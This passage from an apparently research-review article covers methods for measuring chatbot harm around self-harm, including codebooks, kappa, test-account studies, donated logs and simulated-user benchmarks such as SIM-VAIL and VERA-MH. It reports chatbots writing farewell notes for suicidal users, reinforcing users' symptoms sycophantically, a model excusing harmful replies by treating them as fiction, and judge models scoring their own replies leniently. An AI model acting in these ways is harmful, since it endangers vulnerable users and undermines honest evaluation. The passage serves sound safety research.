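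A fidelity score can make that reply look like the worst of the four. Under the Moral RolePlay formula, a single break in character rated at maximum severity would lower the score by 3 points out of 5, as much as 20 turns of dialogue would add. It would be fairer to leave out any turn where the conversation gave the model good reason to break character, and score fidelity on the rest. As with the paired letter requests, a second run without the distress cue would show whether the model also interrupts a user who has only talked about knights. That interruption should count against the model.

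*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) came close to this by scoring a game's antagonist on four separate principles: staying menacing, staying in character, respecting the player's safety signals (including a safeword), and keeping the intensity right for the genre. Three models each had 240 eight-turn conversations with simulated players. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4, overrode the safety signals in 58 and 62 per cent of conversations, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in the opposite direction, breaking character in 73 per cent.

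Claude Haiku 4.5 would have looked like the failure in a test of fidelity alone, while a test of safety alone would have hidden how often it broke character. The rates are higher than ordinary players would see, because the method deliberately returns to situations that have already caused failures. Some of Claude's breaks may also have been reasonable, since they were concentrated in conversations where the player had tried to stop the scene or step outside it, and staying in character at that point is not obviously better role-play.

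### Whether fidelity and safety must conflict

Some researchers treat fidelity and safety as more or less inherently in conflict. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), which presents a method for improving role-play, warns that immoral characters played more faithfully are also easier to exploit. The argument for a necessary conflict is roughly that a faithful model does what its character would do, a harmful character would give the user harmful help, and giving that help is unsafe, so a faithful model must be unsafe.

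A model that plays a character faithfully does what the character would do, but only inside the story. A scene in which a warlord poisons a rival works just as well without a recipe for the poison. Speech is the exception, because a character's words are also real words on the user's screen. If the warlord dictates a complete letter, the user receives a letter they could use outside the story. Even then, the model can leave out the full text, as novelists often do, unless the user insists on reading every line.

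A harmful character would also often not help, because villains are selfish, suspicious and contemptuous. Maeve lost 5 points for being too forthcoming, so a more faithful Maeve would have told her listener less. Qin and colleagues used this in a defence that trains models to refuse based on the character's own standards, such as a thief's professional pride. They report that it reduced harmful compliance with less loss of fidelity than standard defences, which makes the conflict between fidelity and safety smaller but does not remove it.

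The remaining premise is that such help is unsafe. This is true when an at-risk user asks for a farewell note, but not for many other requests that sound dangerous, including most requests to write a villain's threats.

Measurements over long conversations only partly fit a simple exchange of safety for fidelity to a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models eight fictional personas and followed them for more than 100 rounds. At the start, models with personas answered more unsafe questions than the same models without them, but they also refused more harmless ones, which such an exchange would not predict. As the conversations went on, fidelity faded and refusals of unsafe questions rose. The researchers explain these changes as a drift back to the models' default behaviour. Safety improved because the default was safer than the persona, and with a cautious, kindly persona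 the same drift could make a model less safe. Larger models showed smaller differences in both respects, though the differences did not disappear.

A narrower conflict remains when a user shows real signs of risk. The user may want the warlord to stay in character, but the model may have to step out of the role. However skilfully it does so, its fidelity falls in that turn, because fidelity is defined as keeping to the role. A human game master who stopped a game to ask whether a player was all right would be making the same choice, and the other players probably wouldn't call it bad acting.

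## Methods from research on online harm

Researchers had to sort harmful posts about self-harm from harmless ones long before chatbots could write about the subject. A forum post about a suicide attempt might be a plea for help, a warning to others or a set of instructions, and some are all three. Researchers read and classified posts, interviewed the people who wrote them, or opened accounts and recorded what a platform showed them. They have since applied all of these methods to chatbots.

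### Codebooks and coders

In content analysis, researchers read a sample of material and record which features from a fixed list each item has. The list is a codebook, each feature is a code, and the readers are coders. A useful codebook entry names the code and explains when it applies. *Self-Reported Tianeptine Experiences on Reddit*, a study of posts about a drug, gave each theme a short label, a working definition, criteria for inclusion and example summaries. An entry for facilitation by a chatbot could follow the same pattern. It could list a farewell note for a suicidal user as an example that counts and a serious short story as one that doesn't.

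Coders then pilot the codebook on a small sample, compare their answers and rewrite the entries that caused disagreement. For *Prevalence, Themes, and Partisan Differences in US State Legislator X Posts*, which examined politicians' posts mentioning suicide, three team members read 50 posts and revised the codebook, then repeated this twice with 25 posts each time. After the pilot, coders work through the main sample separately. If they discussed each post as they went, they would agree on nearly everything, and their agreement would not show whether someone else could apply their definitions.

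The codebook for *Digital mental health and hidden support*, a study of self-injury posts on TikTok, had 103 variables, including whether a post romanticised, normalised or encouraged self-injury. Two trained researchers tried it on 30 posts and agreed more than 85 per cent of the time.

Content analysis can show how common a feature is in a body of material. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 100 YouTube videos in which 53 were educational and 26 discouraged self-harm. In another analysis, 11 of 40 videos giving first-aid tips also told viewers that self-harm was acceptable if they took certain precautions.

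Content analysis cannot show what a post meant to its author or what a reader did with it. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram*, a review of ten studies, notes that none of the six that analysed content had contacted the people who posted it, so nobody could confirm whether a given image had a suicidal meaning. Interviews can reveal some of what a coder cannot learn from the image alone. For *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere*, researchers interviewed 59 adolescents who had posted pictures of their own injuries. One had relapsed after a year without self-injury and thought that posting anonymously might help because they had to hide it in everyday life.

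For facilitation, then, a coder can judge whether a text would make self-harm easier for someone in a described situation. Researchers would need interviews to learn whether it did so for a particular person, and even then people may not remember or may not want to say.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, such as the TikTok coders' 85 per cent, can mislead when a code is rare. Two coders who marked every transcript "no facilitation" without reading any would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement that researchers observe, *p*ₒ, with the agreement they would expect by chance, *p*ₑ:

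κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two coders read the same 100 transcripts and each marks 5 as facilitation, but they have only 2 of those transcripts in common.

| | Coder B: facilitation | Coder B: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: facilitation | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Coder A: none | 3 | 92 | 95 |
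| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The coders agree on 2 + 92 = 94 transcripts, so *p*ₒ is 0.94. If each had marked 5 per cent of transcripts at random, both would have said "facilitation" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time and "none" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.905. Kappa is therefore 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. It is low because both coders marked only two of the eight transcripts that at least one of them marked as facilitation.

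If each coder had instead marked half the transcripts as facilitation, the same 94 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. Researchers should therefore report kappa for each code separately, and preferably publish the two-by-two table too. The researchers who studied the Reddit posts reported separate kappas, based on 50 double-coded posts. In a sample that small, a code that applies to 5 per cent of posts would appear two or three times, and a single changed decision could alter kappa substantially.

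A high kappa also doesn't show that the definition is good. For *Exploring Behavior of People with Suicidal Ideation*, suicide prevention specialists coded comments from a Chinese online community. They counted only explicit statements and discarded ambivalent ones, such as a comment from someone who wanted neither to live nor to die. Coders will agree more easily under such a narrow rule, but it excludes indirect signs of distress.

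### Test accounts

In a test-account study, researchers pose as users, often teenagers, and record what a product does. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed and suicidal, one was fixated on losing weight and one wanted to try alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and allowed up to two hours per conversation. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, wrote farewell notes for the suicidal persona 72 minutes after registration.

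The researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers. They read all 1,200 replies and labelled each one harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 replies (53 per cent) harmful, and 297 of these also suggested a follow-up.

The second researcher could see the first one's answer, so this check is weaker than independent coding. The group also published no kappa. The definition of harm covers more than facilitation, and two-thirds of the prompts concerned eating disorders, alcohol or drugs. None of the published prompts asks for a farewell note, so the notes came from the unscripted part of the conversation and are not counted in the 53 per cent.

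Another reason for caution about the 1,200 replies is that whether a reply was harmful depended almost entirely on the prompt. Through the API, 36 of the 60 prompts drew at least one harmful reply, and 638 of their 720 replies (89 per cent) were harmful. The other 24 prompts drew none in 480 attempts. For most purposes, the sample size was therefore 60 prompts.

In the ChatGPT app, 45 of the 60 prompts drew harmful replies. Fewer did through the API, even though each prompt was sent there 20 times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the app may have made the model more compliant. Earlier messages in each conversation and the researchers' habit of asking again after a refusal may also have contributed.

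Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and then supplied detailed, personalised plans for it. OpenAI responded that it was still refining how ChatGPT handles sensitive situations, TribLive reported.

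ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes a test of Character.AI by adults posing as five children aged 12 to 15. They chose ten characters for each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions, and talked to each for 15 minutes. They then kept the 26 characters that offered ideas of their own and asked questions, and talked to those for another 30 to 60 minutes. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies:

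| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The total works out to about one harmful reply every five minutes. This rate depends on how fast the tester types, so comparing Character.AI with another product would require the share of all replies that were harmful. The categories also combine self-harm with violence, so readers can't tell from the table how often a character facilitated self-harm. Character.AI argued that the accounts should have triggered its extra protections for minors, according to Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens*.

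In both studies, the testers sometimes steered the conversations. The ChatGPT testers accepted the chatbot's suggestions when they expected these to lead to new harmful content. The Character.AI testers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, though in other conversations the character did. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary teenager would receive such replies.

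The criticism matters less for a claim about harmful compliance, which by definition begins with a request. Real users also press chatbots, as Sophie Rottenberg reportedly did. If a persistent child can obtain a farewell note in 72 minutes, the developer has a problem to fix, even if few children try. Steering is a much bigger problem for the claim that a chatbot introduces harmful subjects by itself. To support that claim, testers have to record who raised each subject first. ParentsTogether's total does not separate subjects raised by testers from those raised by the chatbot, although readers could do so using the full transcripts the group published.

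### Donated conversations

Real conversations are free of steering by testers, but few people share their most painful ones. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who had experienced psychological harm from chatbots. Relatives helped collect some of the logs, which contained 391,562 messages in total. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking, and one had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

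The researchers started with 53 codes and cut them to 28 over several rounds of reading, annotation and revision. They had a language model apply the codes and checked its work on 560 messages. Agreement among the human coders was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two coders, and Cohen's kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.57. Half of the 560 were messages that the model had already marked as positive. This is a sensible way to find enough examples of rare codes, but the agreement figures therefore don't describe performance on ordinary messages, where a rare code would produce more false alarms for every true case.

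For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. Because 9.9 per cent of 69 is about seven messages, the figure is good evidence that such replies occur in real use, but it does not reliably estimate how often.

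Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision before the model could distinguish role-play from users' sincere statements reasonably well. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A single code of "fiction" or "sincere" could not describe that whole conversation.

Donated logs also have a strong selection bias. The researchers recruited partly through a support group for people harmed by chatbots and partly through journalists, and they excluded logs without signs of delusion. People who used a chatbot in a crisis and felt better afterwards had no reason to volunteer. The sample also lacks people who were too ill or too ashamed to take part, and most of those who died. These omissions bias estimates of harm both upward and downward, and adding more volunteers from the same places would not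 remove the bias. A random sample from a company's records would remove it, but outside researchers have no access to one.

### Replaying old conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used logs from 18 of these people to test newer models. They cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and kept those that clearly showed the behaviour under study. For each user message in a window, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and collected one reply, which they left out of the context for later messages. An automated judge, GPT-5.1, scored each reply from 0 to 10 on the relevant code. For the codes on harm, the behaviour counted as present at a score of 5 or more.

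Two of the 16 codes record whether the chatbot facilitates self-harm or violence, with one code for each, and another two record whether it discourages them. The codebook describes facilitating self-harm as providing methods or guidance that enable it. A farewell note doesn't fit that description well, so a model that wrote one might not be coded as facilitating self-harm.

| | Facilitates self-harm | Discourages self-harm |
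|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.0% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 5.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, never facilitated self-harm but hardly ever discouraged it. Recording only facilitation would have ranked it level with GPT-5.4. Counting refusals would have been even less informative, because a classifier labelled only 5.4 per cent of replies across the whole test as refusals.

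These percentages come from a small sample. The code for facilitating self-harm had 21 windows from five people, or roughly 200 replies, so the difference between 7 and 3 per cent is about eight replies. For both kinds of harm together, GPT-4o's rate was 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 15.2.

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when Moore and colleagues reran it on the same conversations, its rate of facilitating either kind of harm was 6.7 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent in the originals. Much of this drop is to be expected because the conversations were chosen for being harmful. If a model facilitates self-harm in a random 5 per cent of its replies, a researcher who reads 1,000 replies, keeps the 50 harmful ones and reruns the model at those 50 points will see the rate fall from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent,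 although the model has not changed. In practice, some messages draw harmful replies much more reliably than others, so the rate falls less than in this example.

Selection probably doesn't fully explain the drop. The researchers also chose windows in which the chatbot had discouraged self-harm, so selection should have lowered the rerun rate for that code too, but that rate rose slightly. They suggest that the live product may have differed from the model they reran, for example in its system prompt, its memory of other conversations or its exact version. They also could not identify the models that produced about a quarter of the original replies.

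A developer who compared a new model with the original transcripts would therefore overstate its progress. It is fairer to rerun the old model under the same conditions and compare the two models.

Unlike live testing, replaying requires the tested model to continue a conversation that another model helped to create, and the tested model might never have let the conversation reach that point. But it also receives a real person's words, including oddities that a simulated user may struggle to imitate. Researchers can also vary the history. When they added 350 earlier messages, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

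The researchers also read the reasoning that a larger Qwen model produced before its replies. In it, the model frequently classed harmful replies as compliant with safety policy by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. The users in these logs had been deluded and harmed, so this is direct evidence that a model can treat a conversation as fiction when the user does not.

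### Ranking harms by severity

Coders who agree that a reply is harmful may still disagree about how bad it is. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, studied how people judge severity. They asked 40 experts, mostly in content moderation and policy, and 12 ordinary social media users to sort 20 cards from most to least severe and explain their choices as they went. Each card named a category of content, such as suicide promotion or spam, and participants could give several cards the same rank.

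The researchers used these explanations to derive four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that make a harm seem better or worse. The dimensions include the intent of the person responsible, the number of people affected, how urgently someone needs to act, how vulnerable the target is and how much choice the harmed person had (agency).

Much of the disagreement about self-harm came from differing views about agency. Some participants reasoned that people who view content promoting self-injury still choose whether to act on it, and so ranked it below harms that others inflict. On average, the ordinary users considered the category less severe than the industry experts did. With only 12 ordinary users, this is weak evidence about the public, but the reasoning matters for chatbots. A rater who thinks this way will rate every case of harmful compliance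 as less severe because the user asked for it, even a farewell note for someone in an acute crisis, whose request is poor evidence of a free and settled choice.

Personal experience also changed the rankings. A participant who belonged to support groups for mothers of people with addictions ranked hard drug sales as highly severe, while another put them near the bottom, reasoning that buyers know what they are doing. Culture may matter as well. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries to compare their judgements of severity. They were concerned with cases such as a moderator in Hyderabad reviewing a post from Austin.

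A tester who wants a severity scale for chatbot replies should give each grade a description and an example instead of asking raters how bad a reply feels. The grades only rank replies in order of severity. If 1 is a missed distress cue, 2 an edited farewell note and 3 usable information about methods, the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily equal to the step from 2 to 3. An average of 2 could mean that every reply was graded 2, or that half were graded 1 and half were graded 3. It is safer to publish the number of replies at each grade.

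### Working with self-harm material

Scheuerman and colleagues considered it unethical to show participants real examples of harmful content, even participants who moderated content for a living, citing the trauma that professional moderators suffer. Their cards carried short written descriptions instead. Coders of chatbot transcripts can't avoid the text altogether, but a team can limit their daily exposure, let them skip material without giving a reason, and use an automated judge to remove the plainly harmless replies first.

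Donated logs raise harder privacy questions. They contain the names and troubles of people who never agreed to take part, and a relative may have to decide whether to donate the logs of someone who has died. For *DelusionEval*, the researchers used software to replace names, and eight team members then searched the selected windows for identifying details the software had missed. They could not do this reliably for the longer histories, so they did not release those. They offer the shorter windows only to researchers who sign a data use agreement.

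Studies that use test accounts put no user in danger, but publishing their materials can. *Fake Friend* includes its complete list of prompts and the full text of a farewell note. This lets other researchers repeat the test, but a teenager in distress could use the same prompts. Giving researchers controlled access to the full materials and publishing only general descriptions would keep most of the scientific benefit.

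People who have lived through suicidal crises or self-injury may recognise phrases that an outsider would read as harmless, and they know which well-meant replies felt like a dismissal. Scheuerman and colleagues note that people who struggle with self-injury have viewed such content very differently from the study's participants, and suggest that some groups may be poorly suited to judging its severity. This is a good reason to involve people with lived experience while the codebook is still a draft. However, no one person should be treated as speaking for all of them, and reading the material may distress them more than it does other coders.

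### Posts and private replies

The person who writes a post about self-harm may be the one most at risk, and moderators who delete it may silence someone asking for help. Much of the caution in research on social media comes from this concern. A chatbot's reply has no human author, so a developer can prevent a harmful reply without silencing anyone, but the same caution still applies to what the user writes.

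A post also has an audience. For *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?*, researchers asked young people how other users had responded to announcements of suicide, and coded worried reactions as one category. Strangers can argue with a post, report it or contact its author. When someone makes the same announcement to a chatbot, nobody else sees it, and the chatbot's reply may be the only response they get.

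Because many people see the same post, coders can reasonably judge its likely effect on a typical reader, and a severity scale can treat a larger audience as a greater harm. Such a scale would give a low rank to a farewell note written in a private chat because it reaches one person. But the chatbot wrote the note for that person, at their request and often using details of their life, so the coder has to judge its likely effect on that user.

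## Simulated users and automated judges

Few people donate their conversations about suicide, so testers often use simulated users and automated judges. The score then depends on both models as well as the chatbot, but testers usually report it as a property of the chatbot alone.

### From a profile to a score

A tester first writes a profile of the simulated user, which should specify the user's vulnerability, what they want from the chatbot and how openly they will talk about risk. To test facilitation, the profile might describe a man with severe suicidal thoughts who wants help with a farewell note but will only hint at the reason. The tester puts these details in the simulated user's system prompt, usually with instructions about style.

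Getting simulated users to write like real people takes work. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report that their early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, put their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers now tell them to write as the person in the profile would, and to leave once the chatbot has nothing more to offer. Many conversations end with the simulated user apparently giving up in frustration.

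The two models exchange messages until the simulated user leaves or the conversation reaches a set limit. The tester runs each pairing more than once to allow for chance variation.

The judge can score each turn (one message from the user and the reply to it) or the conversation as a whole. Turn scores show when the replies became harmful, but averaging them can hide a single seriously harmful reply. If a chatbot writes a farewell note in one turn out of ten, and the judge gives that turn 10 and the others 1, the average is 1.9. A facilitation score should therefore record whether the chatbot facilitated self-harm at any point.

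Clinicians check the judge by rating a sample of the same material without seeing the judge's scores. The tester then combines the scores by chatbot, type of user and type of harm. An overall average depends on the mix of profiles, much as a refusal rate depends on the mix of requests.

### SIM-VAIL

SIM-VAIL, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, applies this method to mental health in general. The preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), describes 30 user profiles, each pairing one of five vulnerabilities with one of six aims. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The aims are to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance, become a substitute for other people, play down symptoms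 or glorify them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated every user in conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. Each user had three conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 810. The judge scored each conversation on 13 dimensions of mental health risk, including sycophancy, dependence and the enabling of self-harm. Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least worrying behavior and Grok 4 the most. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

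Concerning behaviour tended to build up over the conversation, most steeply with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some got gradually worse, some became worrying soon after the first turn and stayed that way, and others worsened and then recovered. Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute much of this to loops in which a reply that would normally be supportive reinforces a particular user's symptoms. For example, a depressed user says that everything is hopeless, and the chatbot calls their withdrawal understandable. The user feels understood and withdraws further, and the chatbot keeps agreeing.

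The researchers also argue that reducing one harm can increase another. The largest pattern in how the 13 scores varied together accounted for 62 per cent of the variation and ranged from good replies to generally bad ones. The next accounted for under 9 per cent and separated conversations that fostered dependence or avoidance from those with overt harm, such as hostility to others. epachesky's *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail* quotes the researchers' example of a chatbot that enables less overt harm "at the cost of promoting emotional dependence". Such a chatbot might decline to write a farewell note and instead promise that it will always be there for the user.

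This is weak evidence for such trade-offs, though they are plausible. The second pattern describes what remains after accounting for general badness, and nobody changed a chatbot to reduce one harm and then measured the others. The size of the first pattern suggests that most of these harms rise and fall together.

SIM-VAIL cannot be used to calculate a facilitation rate. The supplement to the published article, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, contains the instructions for all 30 simulated users. None of these instructions tells the user to ask for a story or a note, and they forbid users to ask for methods. The closest profile is a depressed user who sees their suffering as profound and wants the chatbot to agree, and the preprint reports more enabling of self-harm with that user. But the self-harm score covers both enabling self-harm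 and failing to respond to it, so a chatbot that helped with a note could get the same score as one that missed a hint.

### What the reviewers questioned

In the peer review, which *Nature Medicine* also published, one reviewer pointed out that rising scores do not prove a loop, because a chatbot might get worse in any conversation about mental health, whatever the user said. Nour, the article's senior author, and colleagues responded with two experiments on more than 500 conversations that contained a clearly concerning reply.

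In the first experiment, the researchers made the user's preceding message calmer and regenerated the chatbot's reply. The new reply was much less concerning than one regenerated after the original message. In the second experiment, they replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next reply scored about 0.7 points lower on the ten-point scale than in the unaltered version, and the fifth still scored about 0.4 points lower.

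These experiments are good evidence that each side influences the chatbot's later behaviour. They don't show how a real user would change, because the simulated users had instructions to keep pursuing their aim. The first experiment also shows how much a chatbot's score depends on how hard the user pushes. The University of Oxford therefore warns against treating SIM-VAIL's results as estimates of how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

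The same reviewer objected that ten turns is very short compared with the thousands of messages that preceded some recent deaths, and that Nour and colleagues had filled in the missing turns of shorter conversations by repeating the last score. They accepted the first point as a limitation. To answer the second, they continued the shorter conversations to ten turns, which raised the average score by only 5.4 per cent.

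The reviewer also asked whether models are lenient towards their own replies. Four of the chatbots rescored the conversations, and each rated its own replies as less concerning than the other three did, by 0.9 points on average. The gap was 1.76 points for Grok 4 and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers replied that their main judges were not among the chatbots under test. That is true of the judges that scored whole conversations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual turns, played the users and was one of the nine chatbots tested. Its leniency was small, so this probably had little effect on the scores. A tester could still avoid the problem by using a different model for each job.

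The turn-level judge received only one message and its reply, and criticism of this remains largely unanswered. Nour and colleagues considered it too expensive to rescore every turn with the preceding conversation. A test of facilitation would need that context, because the verdict on a farewell note depends on the earlier messages.

### VERA-MH

VERA-MH, developed by the American mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk. Belli and colleagues have expanded it from 10 user profiles to 100. Clinicians set the proportions, with 30 users each at high, medium and low risk, and 10 with no risk as a control group. The researchers recommend two conversations per profile, each of up to 30 turns, and two judges. With five dimensions to rate, this produces about 2,000 ratings per chatbot and costs around $220.

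The judge answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions about specific failings, starting with the most serious in each dimension. A "yes" sets the rating for that dimension, and the judge moves on to the next dimension. This makes ratings more consistent and shows developers which failing caused a bad result.

It would also undercount facilitation. Harmful content is in the same dimension as encouraging users to rely on AI instead of people, diagnosing them and glamorising suicide, so if the judge finds one of those first, it may never reach the question about harmful content. Belli and colleagues note that a tester could ask every question instead, and a facilitation score would require this. The tester would also need a question about farewell notes, since the rubric's example of harmful content is information about methods.

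In Bentley's validation study, clinicians rated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The chatbots failed to check for risk more often than they failed to offer a crisis resource. In 53 per cent of ratings for confirming risk, the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, while in only 15 per cent of ratings for guiding users to human care, it had not given a round-the-clock crisis resource. Clinicians recorded information about possible methods in just under 4 per cent of ratings on the relevant dimension.

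The latest results, from May 2026, cover Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. For each model, Belli and colleagues chart the share of conversations at each rating on each dimension, 20 numbers in all. They do not combine these numbers into a ranking, which they acknowledge makes models harder to compare. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) had already reported "meaningful differences" between commercial models, but did not publish their scores.

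Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that Spring Health's own product got a single score of 82 out of 100, up from 76, and outperformed general-purpose chatbots. The company led the test's development, improved the product after seeing where it lost points, and then retested it. The product may well be safer, but a test by an outsider using new profiles would be much better evidence. Belli and colleagues themselves warn that developers could tune a chatbot to the published profiles.

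### Clinicians as users and coders

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, used people both to play the user and to judge the responses. The study was a collaboration between Sentio University in California and the safety research organisation UL Research Institutes. They recruited 43 therapists and trainees, most of whom had treated a suicidal client in the past year.

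The researchers wrote scripts for five fictional clients, each with seven statements. Each statement introduced one risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, and the order of the risk factors differed between clients. Participants put each statement into their own words, sent it to OLMo-2-32b, an open model, and coded the reply before moving to the next statement. They coded 829 replies in all.

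They coded separately whether each reply named the risk directly, expressed concern, encouraged the user to seek support, provided a specific resource and invited further conversation. A reply that only listed a helpline did not count as naming the risk. The five codes came from earlier work at Sentio, which Sentio University's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* describes as a comparison of six major models.

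The researchers gave invitations a separate code and might otherwise have missed that invitations became rarer as signs of risk accumulated. But none of the five codes records facilitation, meaning whether a reply helped the user prepare, so the study would need a sixth.

Clinicians' wording is probably closer than a model's to what a distressed person would write, but the scripts made these users less responsive than simulated ones. The next statement was the same whatever the chatbot had just said, so the conversation could not get steadily worse or recover as SIM-VAIL's did. The method is also slow, because each participant needed a guided session of about 90 minutes to help test a single model, whereas VERA-MH can test a new one without clinicians present.

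### Comparing judges with clinicians

| | SIM-VAIL | VERA-MH | Judd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who played the users | One model | Three models | Clinicians and trainees |
| What each rater saw | One message and the reply | The whole conversation | Their own conversation |
| Agreement between clinicians | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.73, in earlier data |
| Agreement between judge and clinicians | 0.49 | 0.81 | No judge |
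| Realism of users, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.43 for presentation, 2.89 for communication | Not rated |

The agreement figures are not strictly comparable, because SIM-VAIL reports plain correlations and the other two studies report statistics related to Cohen's kappa. Even so, differences in the raters and the scoring probably explain the gap between SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH. SIM-VAIL used 27 doctors recruited online, who scored isolated exchanges on a slider labeled only at the two ends. VERA-MH's six raters all worked for Spring Health, trained together and filled in a form with 30 defined items. Raters from outside the company might agree with one another less.

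It may seem odd that SIM-VAIL's judge agreed with a doctor more than two doctors agreed with each other. This is what one would expect if individual doctors' ratings contain a lot of random error. Suppose that each doctor's rating correlates at *d* with the verdict that a large panel of doctors would reach, that the judge's correlates with it at *j*, and that their errors are independent. Then

*d* × *d* = 0.41, so *d* = 0.64

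*j* × *d* = 0.49, so *j* = 0.77

Under these assumptions, the judge predicts the panel's verdict better than a typical doctor does. If the doctors and the judge share a weakness, such as a bias toward a warm tone, the calculation makes the judge look better than it is. Nour and colleagues also reworded the judge's instructions and got almost identical scores, with agreement of 0.96. This shows that the scores are stable when the instructions are reworded, but they could still be consistently wrong.

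A judge can also agree with human raters on most ratings and still miss some of the harm. In Bentley's study, four different judges caught 77 to 85 per cent of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put at "high potential for harm". If a judge missed facilitation at the same rate, a true facilitation rate of 10 per cent would be measured as about 8 per cent, before counting any false alarms.

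### Users who disclose too neatly

VERA-MH's simulated users often departed from their profiles. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a user had disclosed risk matched the profile only 36.5 per cent of the time, and the mismatches were split about equally between too much disclosure and too little. A tester therefore can't assume that a user who was supposed to hint at risk did so. Judd and colleagues' scripted users disclosed risk more neatly than most real people do, revealing exactly one risk factor per message.

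Simulated users who state an intention they were meant only to hint at can lower a facilitation score, because a chatbot is more likely to recognise danger when the user states it. In an invented example, suppose 50 simulated users are meant to state their intention to die and 50 are meant only to hint at it. If the chatbot helps with a farewell note in 2 per cent of the open conversations and 20 per cent of the hinting ones, the overall rate should be 11 per cent. If 20 of the users meant to hint state their intention instead, the rate falls to 7.4 per cent, although the chatbot has not changed.

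To check for this, clinicians who have not seen the profiles can rate how much risk each transcript discloses, and the tester can report facilitation separately for each level of disclosed risk. The tester should also count how many simulated users asked for the note, since one of VERA-MH's 90 simulated users refused to play the part at all. A conversation in which the user never asked for the note should not count as a refusal by the chatbot.

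The realism ratings in the table also need careful interpretation. SIM-VAIL's doctors saw one message at a time, so they could not have noticed repetition across a conversation, which was the main complaint of VERA-MH's clinicians, who read whole conversations. Belli and colleagues add that therapists may be comparing simulated users with their clients, who talk differently from people typing to a chatbot. Real chatbot conversations are a better standard. To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude.

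### Judges that reward a helpline number

In the earlier data that Judd and colleagues reanalysed, coders agreed most about whether a reply provided a specific resource (0.82), such as an easily recognised helpline number, and least about whether it recognised the risk (0.64). A tester who kept only the most reliable codes could end up measuring just whether replies include a helpline number. OpenAI makes a similar complaint in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), that most tests rely on broad, predefined criteria. More than 80 licensed experts helped to develop the benchmark it presents.

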